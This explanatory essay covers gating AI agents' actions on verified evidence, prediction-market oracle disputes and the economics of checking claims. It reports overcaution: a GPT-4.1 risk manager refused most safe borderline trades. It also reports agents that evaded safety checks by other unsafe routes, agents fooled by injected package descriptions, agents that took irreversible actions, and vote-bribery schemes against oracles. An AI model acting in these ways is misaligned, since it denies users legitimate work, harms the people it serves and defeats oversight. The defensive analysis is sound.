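The gate must look up the evidence itself. If it relied on the model's account of the payment record, a customer who deceived the model would also get past the gate.

The gate also has to cover every way the agent can pay out money. A shop's agent that can't issue a refund, for example, might send a gift card instead. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which safety checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is a single study, and the survey gives its evidence the lowest rating for certainty.

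People should write the gate's conditions, or at least review them closely. On one benchmark in the survey, language models preserved the meaning of plain-language requirements only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time when translating them into a formal planning language. Sterling proves that a correctly built gate enforces its rules whatever the agents propose, but it will also enforce a badly written rule.

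*The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, October 2026) sets out in detail how to fail closed, using signed receipts that state whether a verifier has checked the factual claim behind an action. The verifier marks the claim as verified, contradicted, indeterminate or not evaluated. The action may go ahead only if the claim is verified, the verifier's confidence is high enough, and the claim has withstood an attempt to refute it. A missing, malformed or expired receipt, or one with an invalid signature, also stops the action. Old evidence may be used for a later audit but not to justify a new action.

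The proposal also requires a verifier that crashes or times out to report its own failure rather than a finding about the claim. The gate refuses in either case, but the shop needs to know whether to repair its software or investigate the customer.

This document is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the publisher of many of the internet's technical standards. It has no formal standing or IETF endorsement, and it will expire on 4 April 2027 unless Krausz renews it. Borthwick and Msebenzi's proposal has the same status.

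A strict gate also depends on the accuracy of the verdicts it receives. Krausz reports that a working version of the verifier scored 57.6% on a benchmark of real-world claims in May 2026. A gate that reads the payment database doesn't need such a verifier, because it compares stored values instead of judging whether a statement is true.

### What to do with an unproven claim

An agent can still use an unproven claim to decide what to look up. If another agent writes that Alice approved the refund, the receiving agent knows to search the approval system for her name and the order number. It can also ask the sender for the missing records. When Ghosh's verifier can't read a piece of evidence, such as an oddly written address, it returns instructions for sending the evidence in a form it can check.

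Meanwhile, the agent can do anything easy to undo, such as drafting a reply or queuing the refund for a person to review. But it can't count the claim towards any of the gate's conditions.

Ghosh sensibly suggests showing the model each claim with a label, either "proven" or "the sender says", but it would be a mistake to rely on these labels. Louck and colleagues tried a similar label in their package experiment, presenting each description as the words of its own publisher. The attack still worked in all 72 cases because the agents repeated the label and then reasoned from the claim. Even the strongest wording the researchers could devise let 4.2% of the attacks through. The gate should therefore apply the verdicts itself, so that a model that ignores the labels can write a misleading reply but can't send the money.

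## How are facts settled that no machine can read?

A shop may promise refunds for jackets with a "manufacturing fault", and a design contract may release payment once a logo is "of professional quality". Somebody has to look at the jacket or the logo, interpret the wording and decide, because no database field records the answer.

Prediction markets, where each winning share pays $1, show how such facts are settled when money depends on them. On Polymarket, one of the largest, strangers bet on events described in a few sentences, and smart contracts hold the money until they receive an answer.

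### When the wording is the problem

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. It drew over $200 million in trades. Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders could all see the clothes but disagreed about whether they were a suit worn without a tie or only a matching set. More photographs would not have settled this. The final ruling was no.

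Other markets have had similar problems. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a market on a bitcoin sale that happened before the deadline but became public after it. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled in a dispute over the word "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The 2024 World Blitz chess championship ended with two declared winners, but according to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), Polymarket's system could mark only one outcome as true.

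Even blockchain data can leave room for judgement. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) covers a market on wallets that the analysis company Arkham attributes to bitcoin's unknown creator. The ledger shows whether coins leave those wallets, but the claim about who owns them comes from Arkham.

*Two thousand years of the oracle problem* uses the term "ambiguous events" for questions that honest, informed people answer differently. Careful drafting can prevent some of these disputes, but it is hard to know in advance which words will cause trouble. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes. The best model correctly judged whether a market had been disputed 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from unclear or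 changing evidence. Gaps in the rules may also go unnoticed until an event exposes them, as the summit probably did with the word "suit".

### A bond, a waiting period and a vote

Polymarket settles such markets through UMA, an optimistic oracle, which accepts an answer unless somebody objects. The procedure has four steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, a deposit they lose if the answer is wrong. Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* gives the bond as $750 and the reward for an unchallenged answer as $2.
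2. A challenge period begins, which Kota puts at between two hours and two days. Anyone who disagrees can post an equal bond and dispute the answer.
3. If nobody does, the answer becomes final.
4. If somebody does, people who have staked UMA's own token vote. Staking means depositing tokens that the system can partly take away. Voters submit secret votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. An answer wins if at least 65% of all staked tokens back it.

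On Polymarket, the first dispute over a proposed outcome usually cancels the proposal and lets someone propose again. If the new proposal is also disputed, voters may decide the outcome.

Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes (about 1%) on Polymarket through November 2025. Undisputed answers typically took effect within ten minutes of the end of the challenge period. After a second dispute, the median wait was about three to four days.

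Many disputes concern timing. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in a ruling of "too early", meaning the question could not yet be answered. Another 25% ended in "yes", 19% in "no" and 2% in "unknown".

### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a market depends on whether two companies sign a merger agreement by 30 June. They have announced talks but signed nothing. Paula proposes "yes" on 30 June, and Dan disputes it. The loser forfeits the bond, and the winner receives part of it (OpenZeppelin, 2023). The table uses an assumed share of half.

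| Person | If the ruling is yes | If the ruling is no |
|---|---|---|
| Paula, who proposed yes | Gains $375 | Loses $750 |
| Dan, who disputed it | Loses $750 | Gains $375 |
| A voter with 10,000 staked tokens who votes no | Loses 10 tokens | Gains about 4 tokens |
| A trader who bought 100,000 "yes" shares at 5 cents | Gains $95,000 | Loses $5,000 |

The voter's figures follow from UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which sets the penalty for a wrong or missed vote at 0.1% of the voter's stake. UMA divides these penalties among the voters on the winning side. If those voters hold 70% of the stake, each gains 0.1% × 30/70, or about 0.04%, of their own stake.

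The bonds make careless answers expensive. A correct proposal that nobody disputes earns $2, while a mistake that somebody catches costs $750. If somebody catches every mistake, a proposer breaks even only by being right this often:

750 / (750 + 2) ≈ 99.73%

Dan needs to be right only two-thirds of the time, because he risks $750 to gain $375.

But a $750 bond hardly deters a trader who stands to gain $95,000 from a false answer. Protection against fraud depends on people like Dan noticing the proposal in time, and on the voters.

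### Why voters watch one another

UMA can't check a vote against the truth, so it rewards voters for agreeing with the majority. Let *q* be the probability that the majority will say yes, *g* the gain from being on the winning side and *l* the loss from being on the other. A voter can then expect:

from voting yes: *qg* − (1 − *q*)*l*

from voting no: (1 − *q*)*g* − *ql*

Voting yes pays better whenever *q* is above one half. Whether the companies signed matters only if it affects how other people vote.

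*SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, calls this a Keynesian beauty contest, after Keynes's example of judges who pick the face they expect other judges to pick. The system often works because the truth is a Schelling point, the obvious answer for people to coordinate on. Everyone expects everyone else to name the team that won a football final, for example, but no answer was as obvious for the suit.

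If voters expect a large token holder to back a false answer, they may coordinate on it. Secret voting makes it harder to copy votes, but people can still announce how they plan to vote. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom.

A large holder may also profit from a false result. Voters who win a false ruling pay no penalty and even collect tokens from those who voted honestly. UMA relies on the market to punish them. Stakers must wait a week to withdraw their tokens, and UMA expects the price to fall sharply during that week if a vote has been corrupted. An attack therefore pays if:

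gain from the false result > *d* × *s* × *W*

Here *W* is the value of all staked tokens, *s* is the attacker's share of them and *d* is the fraction by which the price falls. Suppose the staked tokens are worth $20 million and the price falls by 30%. An attacker with 65% of the stake loses $3.9 million, so the attack is profitable only if the false ruling brings in more than that. An attacker with 25% of the stake and enough followers loses only $1.5 million.

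Liu and colleagues compared the money at stake in 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets with the value of the tokens that could decide them. In 24 markets, the possible gain exceeded the value of 65% of the staked tokens, so an attacker could have profited even if the tokens had become worthless. This may overstate the risk, because it assumes that the attacker could capture all the money in the market. But *SoK* found that the five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest held over 65%, so an attacker might not have to persuade many people.

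### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, in a Polymarket market that had drawn about $7 million in trades. According to CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Faces Backlash as $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Bet Resolves Incorrectly*, the market's probability of a deal jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March. Someone had proposed "yes" and someone else had disputed it, but UMA's voters ruled yes even though there was still no deal.

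Users accused one large holder of casting 5 million tokens through three accounts. Polymarket called this an unprecedented governance attack, according to a news report that Liu and colleagues cite. But Polymarket refused to issue refunds. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that Polymarket admitted the market had resolved too soon but denied that this was a "market failure" and stood by UMA's voting process.

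A trader called Tenadome, whose account appears in Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet*, said instead that nobody manipulated the vote. According to Tenadome, the usual large voters, many of them connected to UMA's team, ignored Polymarket's clarification of the rules to collect their rewards and avoid the penalty. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation when similar suspicions arose over Zelenskyy's suit.

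Both accounts may be partly right. Five million tokens would have met UMA's minimum turnout, which was 5 million when the current system launched, but a ruling also needs 65% of the stake. A single holder would probably have needed others to vote the same way, and voters who expected a large block of yes votes had a reason to vote yes too. Tenadome's version is more worrying in one way, because it requires no bribe and no bet on the outcome.

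### What has changed since

Token holders still decide disputed Polymarket markets, as *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes. After the minerals ruling, Polymarket promised clearer rules. By the end of November 2025, the creators of its questions had posted 1,549 clarifications on the ledger, most of them before anyone had proposed an answer. These clarifications help voters but may surprise a trader who bought shares under the original wording.

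Since August 2025, Polymarket's newer contracts have used a version of UMA's oracle that can limit proposals to an approved list of people. According to Nechepurenko's figures, about 0.3% of first proposals in these contracts were disputed, compared with 2.6% under an older version. The approved list may explain part of the difference, but the two versions also handled different questions at different times. A list of trusted proposers might have prevented the premature "yes" in the minerals market, but it would not have corrected the voters.

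Users still complain about how Polymarket settles markets. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process can be manipulated.

Liu and colleagues propose a more thorough fix. Their system would pay people to check the evidence and vote, then let anyone appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could take the stake of anyone who voted for a false answer and use it to compensate users, but the result of the vote would stand. In a simulation where checking a question cost each voter $1 on average, rewards of about $120 or less were enough for 99% of the markets. The design assumes that the reviewer is always right, and it doesn't cover questions with no clear answer. It also depends on a particular authority, which the token vote was meant to avoid.

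### A named body

Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, relies on such an authority from the start. According to Kota, an operations team checks each outcome against sources named in advance, such as official statistics or league results, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases.

A customer who disagrees with Kalshi's decision knows who made it and which regulator oversees the company. Nobody can take over the process by buying tokens. Kalshi also has little direct reason to prefer one answer, because it matches traders on opposite sides and holds enough of their money to pay whoever wins. But customers must trust one company, and its staff have to attend to every market.

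A committee can follow its earlier decisions and explain its reasons, and customers can hold it to them, even though it can't discover the true meaning of "permanent" any more than token holders can.

For most business contracts, a named arbiter seems better than a token vote because the parties can pick someone who knows the subject and has no stake in the result. Token votes are also badly suited to private matters. UMA can verify only events with public evidence that voters can check themselves, such as what jacket a president wore. Its voters couldn't inspect a jacket that a customer returned to a store.

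### A language model as the judge

Chainlink, a company that runs oracles, has tested whether a language model could settle such facts. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) describes a system that rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected web pages, and then had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide the answer from them. The test covered 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets that each had over $100,000 in trades.

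The last column below shows what the model would earn on average if it proposed every answer on UMA's terms and somebody caught every mistake.

| Subject | Accuracy | Average result per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% | −$0.26 |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | −$110.80 |
| Politics | 84.3% | −$116.06 |
| All questions | 89.3% | −$78.46 |

Even in sports, the model fell just short of breaking even. Human proposers can do better partly because they choose which questions to answer and can wait until the result is clear. The model had particular trouble with questions that involved counting or sequence, such as whether Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

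Models have also done fairly well on harder cases. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed markets. DeepSeek V3.1 did best, agreeing with the final ruling in 89.6% of them, while GPT-4o agreed in 78.4%. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the ruling, but a model with web search may have found the ruling anyway.

Both tests measure agreement with a ruling. This method would have marked a model wrong for answering that there was no minerals deal. The scores in Kota's experiment with panels of models have the same limitation, because the experiment uses Kalshi's decisions as the correct answers.

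UMA has since built its own bot, OOTruthBot, which Kota reports is about 90% accurate and costs roughly half a cent per question. The bot is too unreliable to settle a large market alone, but it is cheap enough to check every proposal and alert a person when its answer differs from the proposed one. A false alarm would only waste that person's time.

### A ruling and a fact

All these procedures end in a ruling, which an agent can read as verifiable state even while people still argue about what happened. Nechepurenko calls an answer final when ordinary challenges can no longer change it and the contract can use it, but notes that a final answer may still be false.

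An agent should therefore check that a ruling is final before relying on it. Until the ruling is final, a proposed "yes" is only a claim that someone has backed with $750. The agent should also read the full rules and any clarifications, because a market's title may not match the question the voters answered.

How much a ruling proves depends on who is using it. The traders in the minerals market had agreed to be paid according to UMA's procedure, so the ruling settled who received the money even though it was wrong. A mining company had made no such agreement, so if its purchasing agent had read the "yes" and ordered equipment for Ukraine, the agent would have been acting on token holders' testimony.

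The shop can use the same approach for the jacket. Its returns policy can name an inspector, set a deadline and specify what happens if the inspector misses it. The action gate then checks for the inspector's signed decision on that order, along with the payment record, so the language model never has to judge the seam. The shop should record the result as "the inspector found a fault", not "the jacket was faulty", because another agent may later use that record to claim the cost back from the manufacturer, which never agreed to accept the inspector's opinion.

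## When is checking worth its price?

The shop has to pay its inspector to examine a returned jacket, and the customer has to wait for the decision. Looking up a payment costs the shop almost nothing. Both checks prevent mistakes, but a check can cost more than the mistakes would.

### Trust, refuse or check

Suppose a claim is true with probability *p*. Compared with refusing, acting on it gains *G* if it is true and loses *L* if it is false. A check costs *c* and, for the moment, always gives the right answer. The agent has three options:

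| Policy | Average result |
|---|---|
| Trust the claim and act | *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* |
| Refuse | 0 |
| Check, and act only if the claim is true | *pG* − *c* |

Checking is better than refusing if *c* is less than *pG*, and better than trusting if *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, the average loss from false claims. A check is worthwhile only if both conditions hold.

For order 81, paying a false claim loses the shop $120 (*L*). Suppose paying an honest claim, which the shop owes anyway, keeps a customer who will bring in $20 of profit later (*G*). If 97% of such requests are honest, *pG* is $19.40 and (1 − *p*)*L* is $3.60, so trusting every request earns the shop $15.80 on average. A check that costs $0.50 raises this to $18.90, but one that costs $5 lowers it to $14.40, so the shop would do better to pay without checking.

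A check is worth most when the agent would otherwise be least sure whether to trust or refuse a request. Here, that happens when 85.7% of requests are honest, because trusting and refusing then both earn zero on average. A perfect check is then worth *GL*/(*G* + *L*), or $17.14, so a check that costs more is never worth buying, whatever share of requests is honest.

A check has value only if its result can change what the agent does. If a shop would pay a $5 refund whatever an inspector found, the inspection is worth nothing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this old principle to AI agents in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* They also point out that two checks can be worthless separately but valuable together. For example, a courier's record and a photograph might together justify a $2,000 refund, even if neither would alone. An agent that valued each check separately would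 run neither and refuse the refund.

### Trust attracts liars

So far we have treated *p* as fixed, but it can change as people learn which agents believe them, as they did with Meta's support assistant. A story that fools one AI agent will probably fool other copies of the same model, whereas a shop's clerks differ in what they fall for.

Suppose the shop becomes known for paying every request, and liars arrive until only half the requests are honest.

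| Honest requests | Trust | Refuse | Check for $0.50 | Check for $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | $15.80 | $0 | $18.90 | $14.40 |
| 50% | −$50.00 | $0 | $9.50 | $5.00 |

The shop couldn't have kept earning the $15.80 per request that made trusting look better than a $5 check at 97% honesty. If trusting lowers honesty to 50% and checking keeps it at 97%, the shop loses $50 per request by trusting and earns $14.40 by checking.

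Checking can also stop being worth its price if too many requests are dishonest. If each check costs $5, refusing everyone becomes the cheapest policy once fewer than a quarter of the requests are honest. Someone could therefore shut down the refund service by flooding it with false claims. A $5 deposit, returned if the claim proves true, would make such a flood expensive, but it would also deter some honest customers.

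### Checking only some claims

The shop needn't check every request if a caught liar has something to lose. Let *V* be what a successful lie brings, *F* what a liar loses when caught, and *s* the share of requests that the shop checks at random. Lying doesn't pay if:

*sF* > (1 − *s*)*V*, which means *s* > *V*/(*V* + *F*)

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses a version of this condition that also counts the cost of writing an explanation. For order 81, *V* is $120. The shop has to check every request if a caught liar loses nothing, but only slightly more than one in five if a caught liar loses an account with $480 of store credit.

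Suppose this deters deliberate liars and the remaining 3% of false requests are honest mistakes, which no penalty prevents. If each check costs $5, the shop earns about $15.52 per request by checking a fifth of them and $14.40 by checking them all. If each check costs $0.50, the shop earns more by checking every request, because skipping a check saves $0.50 but loses $3.60 to mistakes on average.

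Economists have used the cost of checking to explain ordinary contracts. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an investor who can learn a firm's profit only through an expensive audit. If the repayment varied with unaudited reports, the firm would report whichever profit meant the smallest payment. So without an audit, the repayment must be a fixed sum. If profits are too low to pay it, the firm asks for an audit and pays less. This contract is a loan with the possibility of bankruptcy. The same reasoning explains insurance with a deductible, where people bear small losses themselves and the insurer verifies only larger ones.

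A shop that refunds any amount up to $50 without checking should expect many claims for just under $50. It would do better to give a flat $10 credit for any complaint and check any larger claim. Nobody could then gain by exaggerating a small problem, though people could still get $10 by inventing one.

Townsend also shows that random checks can beat a fixed rule for which reports to check, and calls this a major criticism of the fixed rule. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, find that when a checker has time for only some cases, the best scheme combines targeted random audits with changes to how much each person receives.

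Random checks work only if the shop keeps making them. Once they have deterred the liars, each check looks like a waste of $5, because the claim in front of the agent is almost certainly true. An agent that decides case by case would stop checking, and the liars would return. Without a firm commitment, the share of false claims tends to settle where checking and trusting are equally good:

1 − *p* = *c*/*L*

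The rate of lying is 4.2% when a check costs $5 and 0.4% when it costs $0.50, so cheaper checks reduce lying even when nobody promises to use them.

Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, studies a checker who can't commit to how often it audits. In the best arrangement, people report to a mediator, who selects a contract at random and shows the checker the contract but not the report. The shop can commit more simply through software, by putting the random selection in its action gate, where a language model can't skip a check that seems pointless.

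### Checks that make mistakes

Real checks sometimes accept false claims and refuse true ones. If a check accepts a share *a* of false claims and refuses a share *r* of true ones, its average result is:

*p*(1 − *r*)*G* − (1 − *p*)*aL* − *c*

When 97% of requests are honest, the shop earns $18.33 per request using a $0.50 check that accepts 5% of false claims and refuses 2% of true ones. That is not much less than it would earn with a perfect check. If the check instead refuses 20% of true claims, the shop earns only $14.84, which is less than it would earn by trusting everyone. It should then drop the check, unless that would attract liars. When half the requests are false, the shop earns $4.50 per request with this worse check, which is more than it would earn by trusting everyone or refusing everyone.

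Errors matter more as the stakes rise. With the better of those two checks, and everything else unchanged, the best policy depends on the possible loss as follows:

| Loss if the claim is false | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Up to about $31 | Trust |
| About $31 to $12,300 | Check |
| More than about $12,300 | Refuse without checking |

Above the upper limit, even a claim that has passed the check is too risky to act on, so there is no point in checking. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy moves through these stages in general, although the middle one disappears if *c* is too high. A perfect check stays worthwhile at any stake as long as *c* is less than *pG*. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that stored a shipping address 60 days ago. It can send printed documents there without checking the address, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The address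 is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the agent can't decide when to check from a score for the memory's reliability alone.

They built a gate on this principle and tested it on 640 simulated tasks. In many of these tasks, the facts had changed since the agent recorded them.

| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Actions allowed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
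| Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| The gate | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

Checking everything still let some harm through, probably because no tool could check some of the facts in the test and some checks gave wrong answers. The gate refused to proceed in those conditions, yet it allowed every safe action and cut the cost of checks by 38%. On the other measure of harm, it scored 7%, not zero. In a second test environment, a simpler version cut the cost of checks by 21.3% but allowed slightly fewer safe actions and completed slightly fewer tasks.

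All these rules require an estimate of *p*, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor one. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, asked a model how confident it was of answering factual questions correctly. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Adjusting that confidence to fit past results reduced the gap to about 3 points.

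With good estimates, the models could judge well enough whether to check. In one game, a prize was hidden in one of several boxes, and opening a box to look reduced the prize. A small model could follow the best strategy when given the odds for each box. On more realistic tasks, instructions or trial-and-error training taught models when to check only if they also received explicit estimates. The shop should therefore estimate *p* from its own records of which past claims proved false. These records will miss lies that nobody caught, so it should occasionally investigate a few accepted claims at random.

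### When forging the evidence pays

A check can be accurate on ordinary claims and still fail against someone who forges the evidence. The error rate *a* then depends on how much the forger can gain. Designers of blockchains express the requirement as an inequality:

cost of corruption > profit from corruption

*STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) defines the two sides of the condition as the least an attacker must lose to succeed and the most the attacker can gain by succeeding. For example, moving the price in a small trading pool often costs far less than the attacker can then borrow. The condition also matters outside blockchains. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) points out that it applies to any oracle that relies on incentives, even one run by a single company. An oracle may have always reported truthfully only because too little money depended on it to make corrupting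 it profitable.

Both sides of the inequality are hard to measure. UMA puts the cost of corrupting its token vote at the price of 51% of the voting tokens, and the profit at the total an attacker could take from every registered contract. But UMA's *Known Issues* acknowledges that other contracts can read the results without registering, which raises the profit without UMA's knowledge. Similarly, if a manufacturer starts paying compensation based on the shop's inspection records, perhaps without the shop's knowledge, a forged record becomes more valuable.

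An attacker may bribe voters instead of buying their tokens. Deb and colleagues show how little this can cost if the only deterrent is that an attack would make the tokens worthless. Suppose 900 participants each hold a $1,000 stake, an honest participant earns $50, and an attack needs 300 participants. The attacker offers each participant who cooperates $60 if the attack fails and $1 if it succeeds.

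- If the attack fails, someone who took the bribe keeps the stake and earns $60 instead of $50.
- If the attack succeeds, everyone's stake becomes worthless, but someone who took the bribe has $1.

Taking the bribe is better in both cases, so everyone motivated only by money takes it. If exactly 300 people do, the attack succeeds and costs $300. If the system instead confiscates the deposits of those who cheated, the attackers lose $300,000. The fall in the token's price barely deters anyone, because it hurts honest holders just as much.

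In an analysis of an earlier version of its voting system, UMA concluded that a bribe of just over twice the normal voting reward could be enough to sway a vote. UMA proposed that token holders respond by raising the reward above any bribe, but they would have to learn of the bribe and act in time.

Companies can be deterred by fines and damage to their reputations. *TEE-BFT* (2025) uses this to calculate how much value a group of data centres with attested hardware can safely protect. If *K* operators must collude, *P* is the chance of detecting them, *F* is the penalty for each, and *β* is the fraction of the value they could take before somebody stopped them, the safe limit is:

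*KPF* / ((1 − *P*)*β*)

The limit is $2.5 million for one operator who could take a tenth of the value and faces a 20% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty. It rises to about $28.6 million if three operators must collude and each adds a separate 20% chance of detection. These figures depend heavily on the chance of detection, *P*, which nobody can observe directly.

Budish (2025) argues in *Trust at Scale* that the kind of trust blockchains provide has severe economic limits. A blockchain must keep paying honest participants enough to outweigh the one-off gain from an attack, so its running costs rise in proportion to the value it protects. Courts and reputations can protect far more value for little extra cost, because the same threat of punishment covers many transactions. For an ordinary shop, a card company that could lose its licence is therefore probably a cheaper trust root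 than a token vote.

The shop also has to count everything an attacker could gain from a forgery. Stealing Alice's login to get one $120 refund may not be worth the effort, but if the login can approve 500 refunds in a night, the attacker could take $60,000. A limit of ten refunds a day reduces that to $1,200 without making the login any harder to steal.

### What words can convey without proof

Economists call statements "cheap talk" when they take no money or effort to make and nobody can check them. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things.

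Suppose the damage to a jacket is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only the customer knows the amount. The shop wants to pay exactly that. The customer thinks $10 more would be fair, and each is less satisfied the further the payment is from the amount they want, in either direction. If the shop believed exact figures, customers would add $10, so it can't take them at face value.

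A rougher report can be honest. Suppose customers call damage under $30 "minor" and anything more "serious", and the shop pays the middle of each range, $15 or $65. A customer with exactly $30 of damage would like $40, which is $25 away from both payments, so has no preference. Anyone with less damage prefers $15 and anyone with more prefers $65, so nobody gains by lying.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that talk takes this form in a broad class of situations, with speakers revealing only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in the proof, and the theorem stands. Communication becomes more precise as interests get closer. If the customer wanted only $2 too much, there could be five honest ranges instead of two. If the customer wanted $25 or more too much, there would be none. A customer who wants as much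 money as possible can convey nothing about the damage.

An agent should therefore consider what the speaker gains if the agent believes them. The Anthropic employee who mentioned the onion law had no evident reason to invent it, but almost everyone who asks for a refund would like the money whether or not the shop owes it.

When people can prove what they know, their silence can be revealing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) with starting the study of speakers who can withhold information but not lie about it. Suppose sellers know that their goods are worth $100, $80, $60, $40 or $20, with equal numbers of each, and can prove it for free. A buyer who sees no proof might offer the average, $60, so sellers of the $100 and $80 goods show their proof. The average among the remaining goods falls to $40, so the $60 sellers show theirs too, and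 then the $40 sellers. Only the $20 sellers stay silent, so the buyer can infer what their goods are worth.

An agent can use this to deal with selective evidence. If the requester cites a test pass from Monday and could easily have cited Tuesday's run, the agent should suspect that Tuesday's run failed. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime. A careful buyer wonders which comparisons the salesman left out.

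An agent can fairly hold silence against a seller only if proof was available and cheap. If proof cost $15 in the example, the $40 sellers would stay silent too, because proof would raise their price by only $10, from the $30 average for silent sellers to $40. An agent that assumed every silent seller had $20 goods would then be wrong about half of them. Most services don't sign receipts, so an AI agent will often meet honest requesters who have no proof to show.

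### Agents that break the assumptions

These results assume that the parties know the relevant probabilities and respond sensibly to incentives, but AI agents may do neither. Bańka and Chudziak tested random checks with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed financial trades and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. Without checkable claims, the risk manager approved only about 9% of safe trades that were close to the permitted limits, and none when it audited every proposal. When the trader attached a short list of checkable claims, such as whether the risk was within the limit, approvals rose above 96% and few bad trades got through.

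The refusals largely reflect the risk manager's instruction to reject borderline trades that lacked checkable claims, but they still show how much honest trading such a rule can block.

It is less clear that audits deterred any lies. Approvals were just as high, and bad trades nearly as rare, when the risk manager audited nothing. In one test, a successful lie gained the trader two points and a detected one lost a single point, with audits of 30% of proposals. Even if every audit caught the lie, lying would have gained 1.1 points on average:

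0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1

Yet only 0.4% of approved trades broke the limits. Under the theory, a self-interested trader would have lied far more often, so the trader's restraint probably came from the model's training or instructions, which an attacker's agent might lack.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found that two models responded differently to identical incentives in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid one's true value, since a lower bid risks losing a bargain and a higher one risks overpaying. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in one. The right bidder won every time with both models, so anyone who watched only the outcome would have missed the difference. A company that replaces one model with another should retest whether its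 incentives work.

A penalty also works only if the liar is still there to pay it. A person who loses a shop account can open another, and an agent's operator can start a new copy under a new name. If new identities are free, *F* is close to zero and random checks deter nobody. A deposit restores the penalty because the liar has paid it in advance.

### The case for believing people

An agent that never acted on a claim somebody could benefit from making falsely would be impossible to exploit. But it would also ignore a great deal of true information, because almost any useful statement could benefit a liar in some circumstances.

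The refund figures show the cost. If no check is available and 97 of 100 requests are honest, refusing everyone saves $360 in false refunds and gives up $1,940 in good business. The shop should accept some fraud as the price of dealing with honest customers. Without a check, trusting is better than refusing whenever:

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*)

This is the 85.7% from the start of the section. The right level of caution therefore minimises the combined loss from believing lies and disbelieving truths.

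Agents also can't entirely avoid relying on what others tell them. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. Checking only shifts this dependence to other sources. The shop's payment database contains what the card company reported, and the inspector's decision is one person's opinion. The shop still has to choose whose word to rely on, and for which questions. In AI agents that supply information, Marchal and colleagues look for qualities including demonstrated competence and statements that others can test. A long record of accurate statements can justify some trust in the next one, unless much more money depends on it.

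Believing an unproven claim is sometimes the cautious choice, and a rule that treated every unproven claim as false would do more harm than the lies it stopped. If a patient says that they are allergic to penicillin, a doctor can usually prescribe something else without asking for proof. Here *L* is the small disadvantage of an unnecessary substitute, and *G* includes the harm avoided if the allergy is real. If *L* is $20 and *G* is $10,000, the doctor should act on the claim even if the chance that it is true is only 1 in 500.

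The argument is weakest for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose a colleague tells an agent that a customer database has a backup, so it is safe to delete the original. Deleting it saves $200. If there is no backup, the company loses $500,000. Even at 99.9% confidence, acting on the claim loses about $300 on average:

0.999 × $200 − 0.001 × $500,000 ≈ −$300

The average also understates the danger. A shop can cover many false $120 refunds from later profits, but not a loss that closes the business. When an action could cause such a loss, the company should limit the worst outcome as well as the average. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents took an irreversible action and only then recognised that they should have declined.

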